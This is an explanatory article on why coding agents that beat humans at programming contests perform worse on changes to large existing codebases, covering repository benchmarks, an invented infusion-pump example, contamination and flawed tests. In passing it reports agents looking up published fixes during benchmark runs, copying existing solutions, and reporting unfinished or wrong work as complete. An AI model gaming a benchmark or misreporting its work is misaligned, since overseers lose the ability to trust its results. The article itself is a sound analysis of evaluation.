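# Why coding models that ace isolated tasks stumble inside large existing codebases

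## What changes when the code already exists

A coding model is a large language model that writes or edits computer programs from instructions in ordinary English. Programmers first used such models to finish a line or write a single function. Many now use coding agents, in which the model works in a loop with tools to search through files, edit them and run the result over many steps. The strongest models beat the best human contestants at programming contests, but agents built on those models are much less reliable when asked to change a large program that other people wrote.

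Isolated tasks and changes to an existing codebase look alike because both end in some lines of code that a computer can test. They differ in where the information needed to write those lines comes from.

### Tasks that come complete

In an isolated task, the problem statement contains everything a solver needs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, an early and widely used set of 164 such tasks, all short Python problems. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, which already contained solutions to existing problems.

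One HumanEval problem gives the model the first line of a function named `incr_list`, a sentence saying that it should return the list with every element increased by 1, and two examples, one of which turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4]. The model can complete the function with `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. Unit tests then check the answer by calling the function with chosen inputs and comparing its output with the correct one. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

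A contest problem is far harder than `incr_list`, but it is also self-contained. The statement defines the input, the output and the time limit, and a contestant who has never seen the organisers' other programs is at no disadvantage. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) defines self-contained tasks as those in which the prompt, the text the model receives, contains everything the solution requires.

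Now take an invented example. An infusion pump is a medical device that pushes a drug or fluid into a patient's vein at a set rate, and a hospital wants a ceiling on that rate. As an isolated task this asks for a function that takes a rate and a limit and returns whichever is smaller:

```python
def cap_rate(rate, limit):
    return min(rate, limit)
```

With a limit of 100, the function returns 80 for a rate of 80 and 100 for a rate of 250. It is correct and will pass any other test on pairs of numbers.

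### Tasks that sit inside a repository

Working software is kept in a repository, or codebase, which GitHub's *Repositories documentation* describes as containing the code, the files and each file's revision history. The files include the project's tests and configuration. The history matters because it records who changed which lines and when, and sometimes why.

Repositories can be very large. Version 7.2 of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has more than 43 million lines of code (Linux Pro Magazine, *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2*, 2026). More ordinary projects run to hundreds of thousands of lines. The 12 popular Python projects used in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) average 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, excluding tests.

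SWE-bench is a benchmark of 2,294 repository-level tasks drawn from GitHub. In each task, the model gets an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request, and the codebase as it stood before the fix. It must produce a patch, a set of line changes that resolves the issue. To build the benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are changes proposed to a project's maintainers. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without each fix, and kept only the cases where the fix made at least one failing test pass.

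The programmer's own patch is usually small. In the median task, it changes about 15 lines inside a single function, in a codebase of nearly 1,900 files, and the issue that prompted it is 140 words long. A contest answer can easily be longer. The work is in finding which lines to change and what the new code must be consistent with.

Newer benchmarks ask for bigger changes without saying much more about them. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had practising engineers write 100 change requests for projects they knew well. The requests say what is wanted but never how to do it, as a senior engineer would when assigning work. The median request is 148 words long, while the median reference solution changes 471 lines. To be fair, a task may depend on an unwritten convention if an agent can discover it from the repository, but not on a fact that appears nowhere in the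 repository. The necessary information is therefore available, as it is in an isolated task, but the agent has to collect it.

The same goes for the pump. Inside its (equally invented) repository, the request has shrunk to one sentence: cap the delivery rate at the configured maximum. Four parts of the code bear on it:

- The screen module takes the rate that a nurse enters, in millilitres per hour (mL/h).
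- The motor driver turns the motor at a rate in microlitres per minute (µL/min). A millilitre is 1,000 microlitres and an hour is 60 minutes, so 1 mL/h is 1,000 ÷ 60, or 16.67 µL/min. A conversion step between the screen and the motor does this multiplication.
- A configuration file holds the limit as the bare number 1,667. The hospital's ceiling is 100 mL/h, and whoever wrote the file put it in the motor driver's unit.
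- The alarm module alerts the nurse when a flag, a stored true-or-false value, shows that the pump has applied the cap.

### One run of a coding agent

A coding model by itself only turns one text into another. To work in a repository it needs a harness, the program that gives the model tools, manages its input and runs the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. If the model responds with a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds with a message instead of a tool call, which may happen only after hundreds of rounds.

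On the pump, a run might go like this.

1. **Task text.** The prompt contains the one-sentence request.
2. **Search.** The agent searches all files for words such as "rate" and "limit". Hundreds of lines match, and it picks a few files that look relevant.
3. **Reading.** It opens the screen module, where the nurse's entry arrives, and the configuration file, where it finds the limit of 1,667. It does not open the motor driver or the alarm module.
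4. **Edit.** It adds `cap_rate` to the screen module and applies it to the nurse's entry, before the conversion step.
5. **Test run.** It runs the project's existing tests. They all pass, because none of them enters a rate above the ceiling: until now the pump had no ceiling.
6. **Patch.** The model produces a final message reporting that the cap is in place, and the changed lines make up the patch.
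7. **Grading.** If this is a benchmark, a script runs hidden tests on the patched code.

The patch is dangerously wrong. When a nurse enters 250 mL/h, the function compares 250 with 1,667 and returns 250. The conversion step turns this into 4,167 µL/min, and the motor delivers two and a half times the intended maximum. The cap takes effect only above 1,667 mL/h, almost 17 times the 100 mL/h the hospital wanted, so if a nurse means 90 and types 900, the pump delivers 900 mL/h. The same line, `min(rate, limit)`, was correct as an isolated task. The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. If the file stored the limit as 100 mL/h and the agent applied the cap after the conversion, the pump would never deliver more than 100 µL/min, or 6 mL/h, even to a patient who needs 80 mL/h.

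A correct patch is barely longer. It compares two numbers in the same unit and sets the flag:

```python
capped = min(rate_ul_min, limit_ul_min)
alarm.rate_capped = capped < rate_ul_min
```

Without the second line, the units would be right, but the motor would run at 100 mL/h and no alarm would sound, so the nurse would still believe the patient was receiving 250 mL/h.

A good agent may well open the motor driver in step 3, and then the run ends differently. Opening it matters so much because the model can get a fact from only two places, which *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) calls recent context and parametric memory.

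Recent context is what the agent has read or the harness has supplied during the task. The context window limits this to the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at one time, counted in word fragments called tokens. OpenAI's specification page for GPT-6 Astra lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's page for Claude Fable 5.1 lists 1 million. At roughly ten tokens per line of code, a million tokens hold about 100,000 lines, which is less than a quarter of the average SWE-bench codebase and a fraction of one percent of Linux. The window also has to hold the instructions, every search result and test log, and the model's own output. Bolin explains that when the text passes a set length, the Codex harness compacts it by replacing the record of the conversation with a shorter one. If a detail is dropped, the agent can recover it only by rereading the file.

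Parametric memory is what the model retains from training and can use without reading anything. It stops at the knowledge cutoff, which is April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1. It may cover a great deal of a famous open-source project, but for a pump manufacturer's private code it covers only what such programs tend to have in common. A model will certainly have learned that 1 mL/h is 16.67 µL/min, but this helps only if something shows that a conversion is needed, and the unit of the number 1,667 appears only in a file the agent did not open. Mohammadi and colleagues define an edit's coherence debt as the number of required facts found in neither the model's parametric memory nor what the agent has read.

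### How hidden tests grade a patch

Hidden tests are tests that the agent cannot see while it works. To grade a patch, the SWE-bench script restores the codebase to its state before the programmer's fix, activates a matching software environment and installs the project. It then adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the script tries to repair its formatting, and a patch that still does not apply scores zero.

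There are two kinds of hidden test. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the requested change is made correctly, so they check that the agent did what the issue asked. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and must still pass afterward. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, they check that the patch has not broken unrelated functionality. Breaking something that worked before is called a regression. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

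An agent that changes nothing keeps every pass-to-pass test passing and fails only the fail-to-pass tests. Other patches fix the issue but break something else, or break nothing but fix only part of the issue. Jimenez and colleagues name these outcomes separately, but the headline score does not distinguish them. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) states that partial fixes, patches that cause regressions and attempts that yield no valid patch all count as unsuccessful.

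For the pump, a fail-to-pass test could enter 250 mL/h at the screen and check that the motor driver receives 1,667 µL/min. The agent's patch sends 4,167 µL/min and fails. A pass-to-pass test could enter 80 mL/h and check for 1,333 µL/min. The agent's patch passes it, as the old code did. The reverse mistake, which accidentally caps the rate at 6 mL/h, would fail both tests, and the second failure is a regression because 80 mL/h worked before the change. To catch these mistakes, the tests must follow the rate from the screen to the motor. If the hidden tests called only `cap_rate`, with a rate and a limit in the same unit, the dangerous patch would pass and count as solved.

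Some recent benchmarks grade more finely. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, each task has a list of weighted criteria, so a run can earn partial credit. Some tasks also have gates, and a run that fails one scores zero, however well it does on the other criteria. One gate forbids any edit to the tests that came with the project. Vrdoljak and colleagues also limit what an agent can find. It has no internet access, and it cannot see the project's later history or open the directory that holds the reference solution and the grader.

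### The steps between the request and a correct change

Outside a benchmark, the project's existing tests and the colleagues who review the patch take the place of hidden tests. For a medical device, safety standards also govern how anyone may change the code. People and agents have to meet the same requirements before a change is accepted.

The work begins with localization, which means finding the files and functions the task requires changing, along with those that bear on the change. For the pump, that means four places in a repository that might have thousands of files. The agent also needs the facts from those places when it makes the edit, but if it read the motor driver two hundred tool calls ago, it may no longer have the driver's unit in its context window. It then has to work out how the parts relate. Someone can read both the screen module and the configuration file and still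 not see that the edit compares numbers in different units. Some of what matters may not be written anywhere in the code, such as why the ceiling is 100 mL/h or whether a doctor may override it in an emergency. The finished change also has to leave everything else working, including the alarm that sounds when the cap applies.

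## How large the gap is

In 2026 AI systems beat the best human contestants at two of the most selective programming competitions. AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, invites the world's strongest competitive programmers to its World Tour Finals, and in mid-2026 OpenAI entered an agent there as an exhibition. The algorithm contest lasted seven hours and had five problems worth a total of 8,300 points (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*). OpenAI's system solved all five, while the best human, tour1st, scored 4,300 (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). All 12 human finalists failed to solve the same two problems (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). The system had also just won the heuristic contest, in which entrants look for the best answer they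 can find to a problem too hard to solve exactly.

In August 2026 Nvidia tested a system on that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, the world championship for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that it scored 535.4 out of 600 under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. The best of the nearly 400 human contestants scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

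Both systems did more than query a model once. OpenAI combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which it released the same week, with a small harness that used extra computation during the contest. Nvidia's researchers trained their models on 22,000 curated contest problems and added a procedure that writes, evaluates and refines many different solutions. On the 2025 olympiad problems, the training raised the score of a smaller model in the same project from 130 points to 291, and the procedure raised it to 468.

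Repeated attempts help in a contest because entrants get feedback on each one. AtCoder judges solutions during the contest, so an entrant soon learns whether a program is correct and can try again for a five-minute penalty. A coding agent gets no such feedback from a benchmark's hidden tests until it has finished.

### Scores on repository tasks

Scores on repository tasks started near zero and have risen quickly. In 2023, Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, resolved about 2% of SWE-bench issues. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports a later score of about 12.5% with SWE-agent, a 2024 harness with purpose-built commands for viewing and editing files. It then reports scores of more than 50% by late 2024 and more than 70% by late 2025. These last two scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 tasks, so the series exaggerates the improvement.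 Some of the fixes were probably also in the models' training data.

Models also score high on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks that engineers wrote from scratch and whose solutions no project ever merged. Vrdoljak and colleagues note that by early October 2026, four models from four companies scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on it.

Vrdoljak's team designed ExpertCrowd-SWE so that the leading models' scores would not bunch together like this, keeping only tasks that were hard for current models. The 100 tasks cover 87 projects and 11 programming languages. Between 1 and 10 October 2026, the researchers ran seven models five times on each task. The median task has ten weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which represent requirements a maintainer would insist on. If a run fails a blocker, its score is capped, for example at 0.60, however many other criteria it meets.

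| Model | Mean score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit in at least one of five runs | Tasks with full credit in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |

The other three models (Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6) averaged 32% to 34% and earned full credit on 1% to 3% of runs.

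A typical run by a leading model completes a good part of the task. Opus 5.5 scored at least 0.4 in 83% of its runs. But a project's owner wants the whole change, and Opus 5.5 delivered that in every run on only 9 of the 100 tasks. On the hardest task, which adds an export format to a compiler called CirC, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%.

The researchers picked the tasks for their difficulty, so the full-credit rate is not an estimate for everyday work. In a smaller choice that favours the models, they discarded any run that hit the 1,000-step limit or the output limit and ran the task again. This happened 27 times with Opus 5.5.

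Nearly all of those projects are open source. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private production code licensed from working businesses. In September, the company tested eight pairings of a model with a harness on ten tasks. In one task, the agent must repair a billing service that issues every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some want an outside service to calculate tax from the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers pay no tax in any case. If the tax service rejects an address, the program must report that and still issue the invoice.

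Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's harness Claude Code, succeeded on 38.8% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra in Codex succeeded on 33.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so only four runs separate first place from second. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, which is a bigger limitation. Vrdoljak and colleagues found that even with 100 tasks, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks was two to ten times the uncertainty from rerunning the agents. Real-SWE's results can show that the best agents still fail more often than not on some real jobs in private code, but they give little indication of how common such jobs are.

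Completion rates fall further when the agent also has to find out what the task is. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 assignments in 101 real projects, each set in a simulated company where a language model plays 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a handoff note of about 200 words and has eight hours. The requirements are spread among six colleagues on average, and the agent has to ask for them, reconcile them with the company's documents and chat logs, and then write the code. The reference solutions add an average of almost 3,000 lines across 60 files (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*). An assignment counts as finished only if every test passes.

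In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests for new behaviour but finished 8 of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% but finished 7. None of the other nine models finished more than one.

To test whether missing information explained the failures, the researchers gave two models the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra then passed almost 79% of the tests but finished the same number of assignments as before. Seed Evolving, the best of the remaining models, also improved its pass rate by about 16 percentage points but finished no more assignments.

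Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague told it to wait. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% concerned one that the agent had already obtained. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests. A real company might be easier or harder to work in than a simulated one, because human colleagues would probably remind an agent that had forgotten to ask again but might also give vaguer answers.

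### Why most tests can pass and the task still fail

If a task has *n* requirements and an agent meets each one independently with probability *p*, it meets all of them with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that meets each requirement 95% of the time would finish about 60% of tasks with ten requirements (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) and about 8% of tasks with fifty (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). To finish half of the fifty-requirement tasks, it would have to meet each requirement 98.6% of the time.

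This makes the SWE-CoWork result less surprising. If each assignment had 20 independent tests, raising the pass rate from 63% to 79% would raise the completion rate from 0.01% to 0.9%, or less than one extra assignment in 100. Supplying the missing requirements removed many errors, but enough others remained to make nearly every assignment fail, so the experiment does not show that those requirements were unimportant.

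Many failed attempts end close to the goal. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), 88 of 165 unfinished attempts at DeepSWE tasks had only one to three tests still failing. The payments company Stripe saw a similar pattern when it tested agents on connecting software to its service. The average score in November was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check (Faisal, 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*).

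However, the formula underestimates how often models fully complete tasks on these benchmarks. If Opus 5.5 met each of ten criteria independently with probability 0.673, its mean score on ExpertCrowd-SWE, it would earn full credit on about 2% of runs, but it did so on 26.6%. The comparison is rough because criteria differ in weight and number, but those differences probably can't explain a gap of more than tenfold. On SWE-CoWork, with a pass rate of 63%, even ten independent tests per assignment would put completion at 1%, but GPT-6 Astra completed 8%.

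This is because failures cluster. Some of the clustering comes from differences between tasks, because an agent does nearly everything right on some and nearly everything wrong on others. Some of it comes from within a task, because many requirements can depend on one fact. In the infusion pump example, an agent that misses the unit of the limit fails every test that enters a rate above the limit, while one that catches it will probably pass them all.

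Suppose a task again has fifty requirements, and an agent understands the design on 90% of its runs. It meets each requirement 99% of the time on those runs and 59% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 95% per requirement (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95), but it finishes about 54% of tasks, compared with 8% for an agent with the same average whose errors are spread evenly across runs.

Requirements can also interfere with each other, which pushes completion below the formula's prediction. In the billing task, the easiest way to report a rejected address is to stop with an error message, but the invoice must still go out. An agent that handles requirements one at a time can meet the first and break the second without noticing.

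### Whether size is the obstacle

Codebase size alone does not seem to stop agents, since they eventually resolved most SWE-bench Verified tasks, which ask for small fixes in large projects. The amount of code an agent has to write may better explain the gap, but results from two relevant benchmarks seem to conflict.

Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, took 522 Python packages, which are bundles of reusable code, and deleted the implementation. A model had to write it again from the package's public interface, with up to five attempts per module (a module is roughly one file of code). The package's own tests then graded the result. An empty package passes some of these tests by accident, and the original may fail a few, so the researchers placed each reconstruction on a scale between the two:

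score = (tests passed − tests an empty package passes) ÷ (tests the original passes − tests an empty package passes)

The packages fall into five bands of difficulty, based on a formula that combines the number of modules and tests and gives more weight to modules. Across 13 models, the mean score fell from 0.393 in the easiest band, where packages average 6 modules, to 0.038 in the hardest, where they average 119. The best model, GPT-5.6-terra, fell from 0.525 to 0.129. Two independently developed agents, OpenHands and Claude Code, declined just as steeply, so one badly designed harness cannot be the cause.

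A further experiment suggests that the difficulty in large packages is making components work together. The researchers gave GPT-5.6-terra a library of working components collected from existing software. When the model could only insert the components unchanged, it scored 0.060 in the hardest band, compared with 0.135 under the same conditions without the library. When it could also rewrite the components to fit the package and each other, it scored 0.338.

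Results are much more hopeful on *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with the AI evaluator METR. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The researchers believe an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. MirrorCode requires every test to pass, so even the best reconstructions of gotree, which passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, count as failures. Under this rule, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, the highest rate of any model when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported the results in June.

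The two studies differ most in what the agent can check its work against. In MirrorCode, the agent can run the original program on any input and see the output, so it can answer almost any question about what the program should do. Jin's team removed the original, leaving the model with an interface and some tests.

MirrorCode also lets the agent decide how to structure the program internally. Epoch AI explains that the tests compare only the final output, character for character. A Python package's own tests usually call its functions directly, so new modules have to match names and data formats that somebody else chose. This is closer to what an agent faces in an existing codebase.

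Spending is another possible explanation. Jin and colleagues spent about $1.55 per task with GPT-5.6-terra, less than a hundredth of the cost of the gotree run, and one of the largest MirrorCode runs cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Allowing eight attempts per module instead of five raised the overall score only from 0.318 to 0.344, but we can't infer from that what a hundred times the budget would do. Weaker models are an unlikely explanation, because Claude Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, scored only 0.237 on the Python packages.

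Larger programs are still harder for agents in MirrorCode. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and did badly on a mathematics package and an email authentication library, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Mercor's undated *ProgramBench* leaderboard covers a similar exercise on 100 programs, ranging up to the database SQLite and the video toolkit FFmpeg. Its highest score is 4.3%.

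In both studies the agent starts from nothing, so neither tests whether an agent can read and safely change a large program that someone else wrote. Together, the studies suggest that agents can produce a great deal of consistent code when they control the design and can compare their work with a running original, but in most repository work they have neither advantage.

### Whether one kind of score predicts the other

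The closest we have to a direct comparison between contests and repositories involves GPT-5.6. A comparable model won at AtCoder in mid-2026. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the released versions, succeeded on 13 of 80 Real-SWE runs, the fewest of the eight entrants. The contest system had extra computation and received a verdict on every submission, so the difference can't be attributed to the codebase alone.

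Shibaev and colleagues ran a more controlled test in August 2026. They took seven openly available models that other developers had retrained on records of agents resolving issues, and compared each with the model it started from. The retraining had raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by 13 to 33 points. The researchers then gave all the models four other tests. Three used Django, the web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified: write a missing method (a function that belongs to a larger unit of code), complete a half-written one, and repair a broken one. The fourth was LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained problems.

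The retrained model did better in 10 of 28 comparisons and worse in 18. For example, retraining raised SWE-agent-LM-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 40.2%, but lowered it from 28.2% to 25.2% on LiveCodeBench and from 47.4% to 40.1% on repairing Django methods. Plausibly, the retraining mainly taught the models to work in the agent's loop by searching, calling tools and delivering a patch in the right form. Those skills could not help on the Django tests, which supplied the relevant file and no tools.

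These were small models, and the researchers gave them one attempt per problem, so minor differences may be noise. Shibaev's team accept that a much stronger model will usually beat a much weaker one at most coding tasks. In their results, Qwen3-32B beat the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on both LiveCodeBench (61.0% to 28.2%) and SWE-bench Verified (23.0% to 7.0%). Contest scores are therefore somewhat useful for predicting repository performance when models are far apart in ability, but much less so when they are close or when a model was trained for contests.

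Even repository benchmarks rank the leading models differently. Claude Fable 5.1 finished five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Real-SWE in September and 17 points behind it on ExpertCrowd-SWE in October, though in different harnesses. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) reuses tasks from several benchmarks, and a different model led on each of three of them. In that study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 17 of 26 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and none of the 28 from DeepSWE. The samples are small, and the researchers counted tasks that crashed or never ran as failures, which may partly explain the zero.

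## What the benchmark scores can and cannot show

Bad measurement could explain part of the gap between contest and repository scores. Contest scores are fairly reliable, because the organisers write new problems every year and give the same ones to people and AI systems. Repository benchmarks have several known faults, which hide part of the gap if they raise scores and exaggerate it if they lower them.

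Most of the evidence concerns two benchmarks. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Scale AI published 731 of them and held back 858, and the other 276 come from startups' code. SWE-Bench Pro tasks require changes to nine functions and 146 lines on average, compared with two functions and 14 lines in SWE-bench Verified, according to *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026).

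### Answers from memory

Both benchmarks rely heavily on code changes that are already public, and AI companies train their models on public code. A model's training data may therefore include the answers, a problem known as contamination.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested for contamination by giving ten models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asking which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On similar tasks from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy and pandas, the models reached at most 53%. The issue text reveals the location in 27% of the Verified tasks, but the difference remained when the researchers left those tasks out.

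A model that names the right file from a bug report may remember the fix, but a programmer who knows Django well could often name it too. Reproducing the exact code is stronger evidence of memory. Liang and colleagues showed eight models the lines just before each changed passage, with no description of the bug, and asked them to continue. The continuations exactly matched at least one passage of the real fix in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks, depending on the model. A few of those passages may be short enough to match by luck.

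Newer models also remember these tasks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models each issue piece by piece, without access to the code, and had human experts check the responses for details that nobody had supplied. Every model produced such details on more than 65% of tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled part of the patch or the tests. Disguising the repositories lowered pass rates by 6.0 to 14.4 points, though not on tasks newer than the models, which gives a rough measure of how much familiarity raises scores.

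OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples of models recalling details of benchmark fixes. Given a task's identifier and part of one sentence, GPT-5.2 wrote out the fix, including the new condition `if username is None or password is None`. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment that another fix had deleted. OpenAI had a second model question these models for up to 15 turns, so the examples show what they can recall when pressed, but not how often they use what they recall.

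GPT-5.2 did use such knowledge in at least one ordinary run. The tests for a Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

An agent can also find the published fix during a run. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that blocking this on SWE-Bench Pro cut Claude Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of a model made by Jain's own company, Cursor, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

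### Tests that wrong patches pass

Hidden tests can miss a faulty patch, as in the infusion pump example. Ma's team ran Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and its patches passed the tests on 85.0%. Language models acting as auditors then tried to write, for each passing patch, a new test that the patch failed and the project's own fix passed. They succeeded on 26.8% of all tasks, nearly a third of the passing patches. That left 58.2% of tasks with a passing patch for which no such test was found.

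Some of the patches that the auditors flagged may be acceptable. If an issue does not specify what should happen with an empty list, for example, a patch can reasonably handle it differently from the project's fix. The auditors may also have missed real errors, because they could search for failing inputs but could not prove that none existed.

Tests written specially for a benchmark have the same weakness. *Veritas* (2026) examines DeepSWE, whose creators wrote their own graders to accept any working solution. Researchers removed one block of changes at a time from each reference patch and graded what was left. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still earned full marks. Some of the removed blocks may have done nothing the task required, but that seems unlikely to explain the result on a third of the tasks.

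### Tests that correct patches fail

OpenAI began its first audit after the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. The researchers selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers independently reviewed each one. They found that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

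The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138 problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. One task asks for a tool to read Python's type hints, notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. A working patch that uses any other name fails as soon as the tests load.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task did not describe. For example, one pull request fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

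OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model struggled with, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems it found make up 16.4% of the 500. The true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the problems, but o3 kept passing those, so their tests probably reject few correct patches. Epoch AI estimates that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed.

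An audit of a different collection reviewed every task instead of starting from failures, and it found many more overly strict tests. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), two AI systems from different companies reviewed 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. To judge a test too strict, they had to produce an alternative fix that they considered valid and show that the test rejected it. They did so for 1,091 tasks (48%), and both systems agreed on 963 of them.

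In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers assisted by AI agents judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The reviewers looked only at flagged tasks, so this estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

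Broken tasks do not always lower scores. The engineers judged weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, to be the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks. The best score on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, but only 482 are sound by the engineers' count, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of these passes, and the model may have remembered or looked up what the issue left out in others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied existing solutions.

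### What a maintainer would accept

A project might refuse a patch that fixes the issue if the code is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. To measure this, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models, released between mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

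Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also showed them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a 34% acceptance rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points below the test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that projects would refuse roughly half of the passing patches. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality and others because they broke something else or did not fix the issue.

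METR favoured the agents in one respect by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. But the agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR therefore does not treat the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do, and suggests that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. All five models are also more than a year old. Ma's result for Claude Opus 4.8 is more recent, but it covers only whether the code behaves correctly, not whether a maintainer would want it.

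METR found little sign of overly strict tests. The maintainers also reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a failed patch for only one of those issues. METR checked whether tests had rejected correct patches that these agents wrote, so its finding does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which checked whether a test could reject a correct patch. An agent's patch can be bad even when the task's tests are too strict.

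### Tasks chosen because models fail them

If all the leading models score 95% on a benchmark, it is of little use for comparing them. One way to make it harder is to drop the tasks that models solve. Suppose a company's engineers file 1,000 requests and an agent completes 800 of them. On a benchmark made from the other 200, the agent would score 0%, or a little more on a second try.

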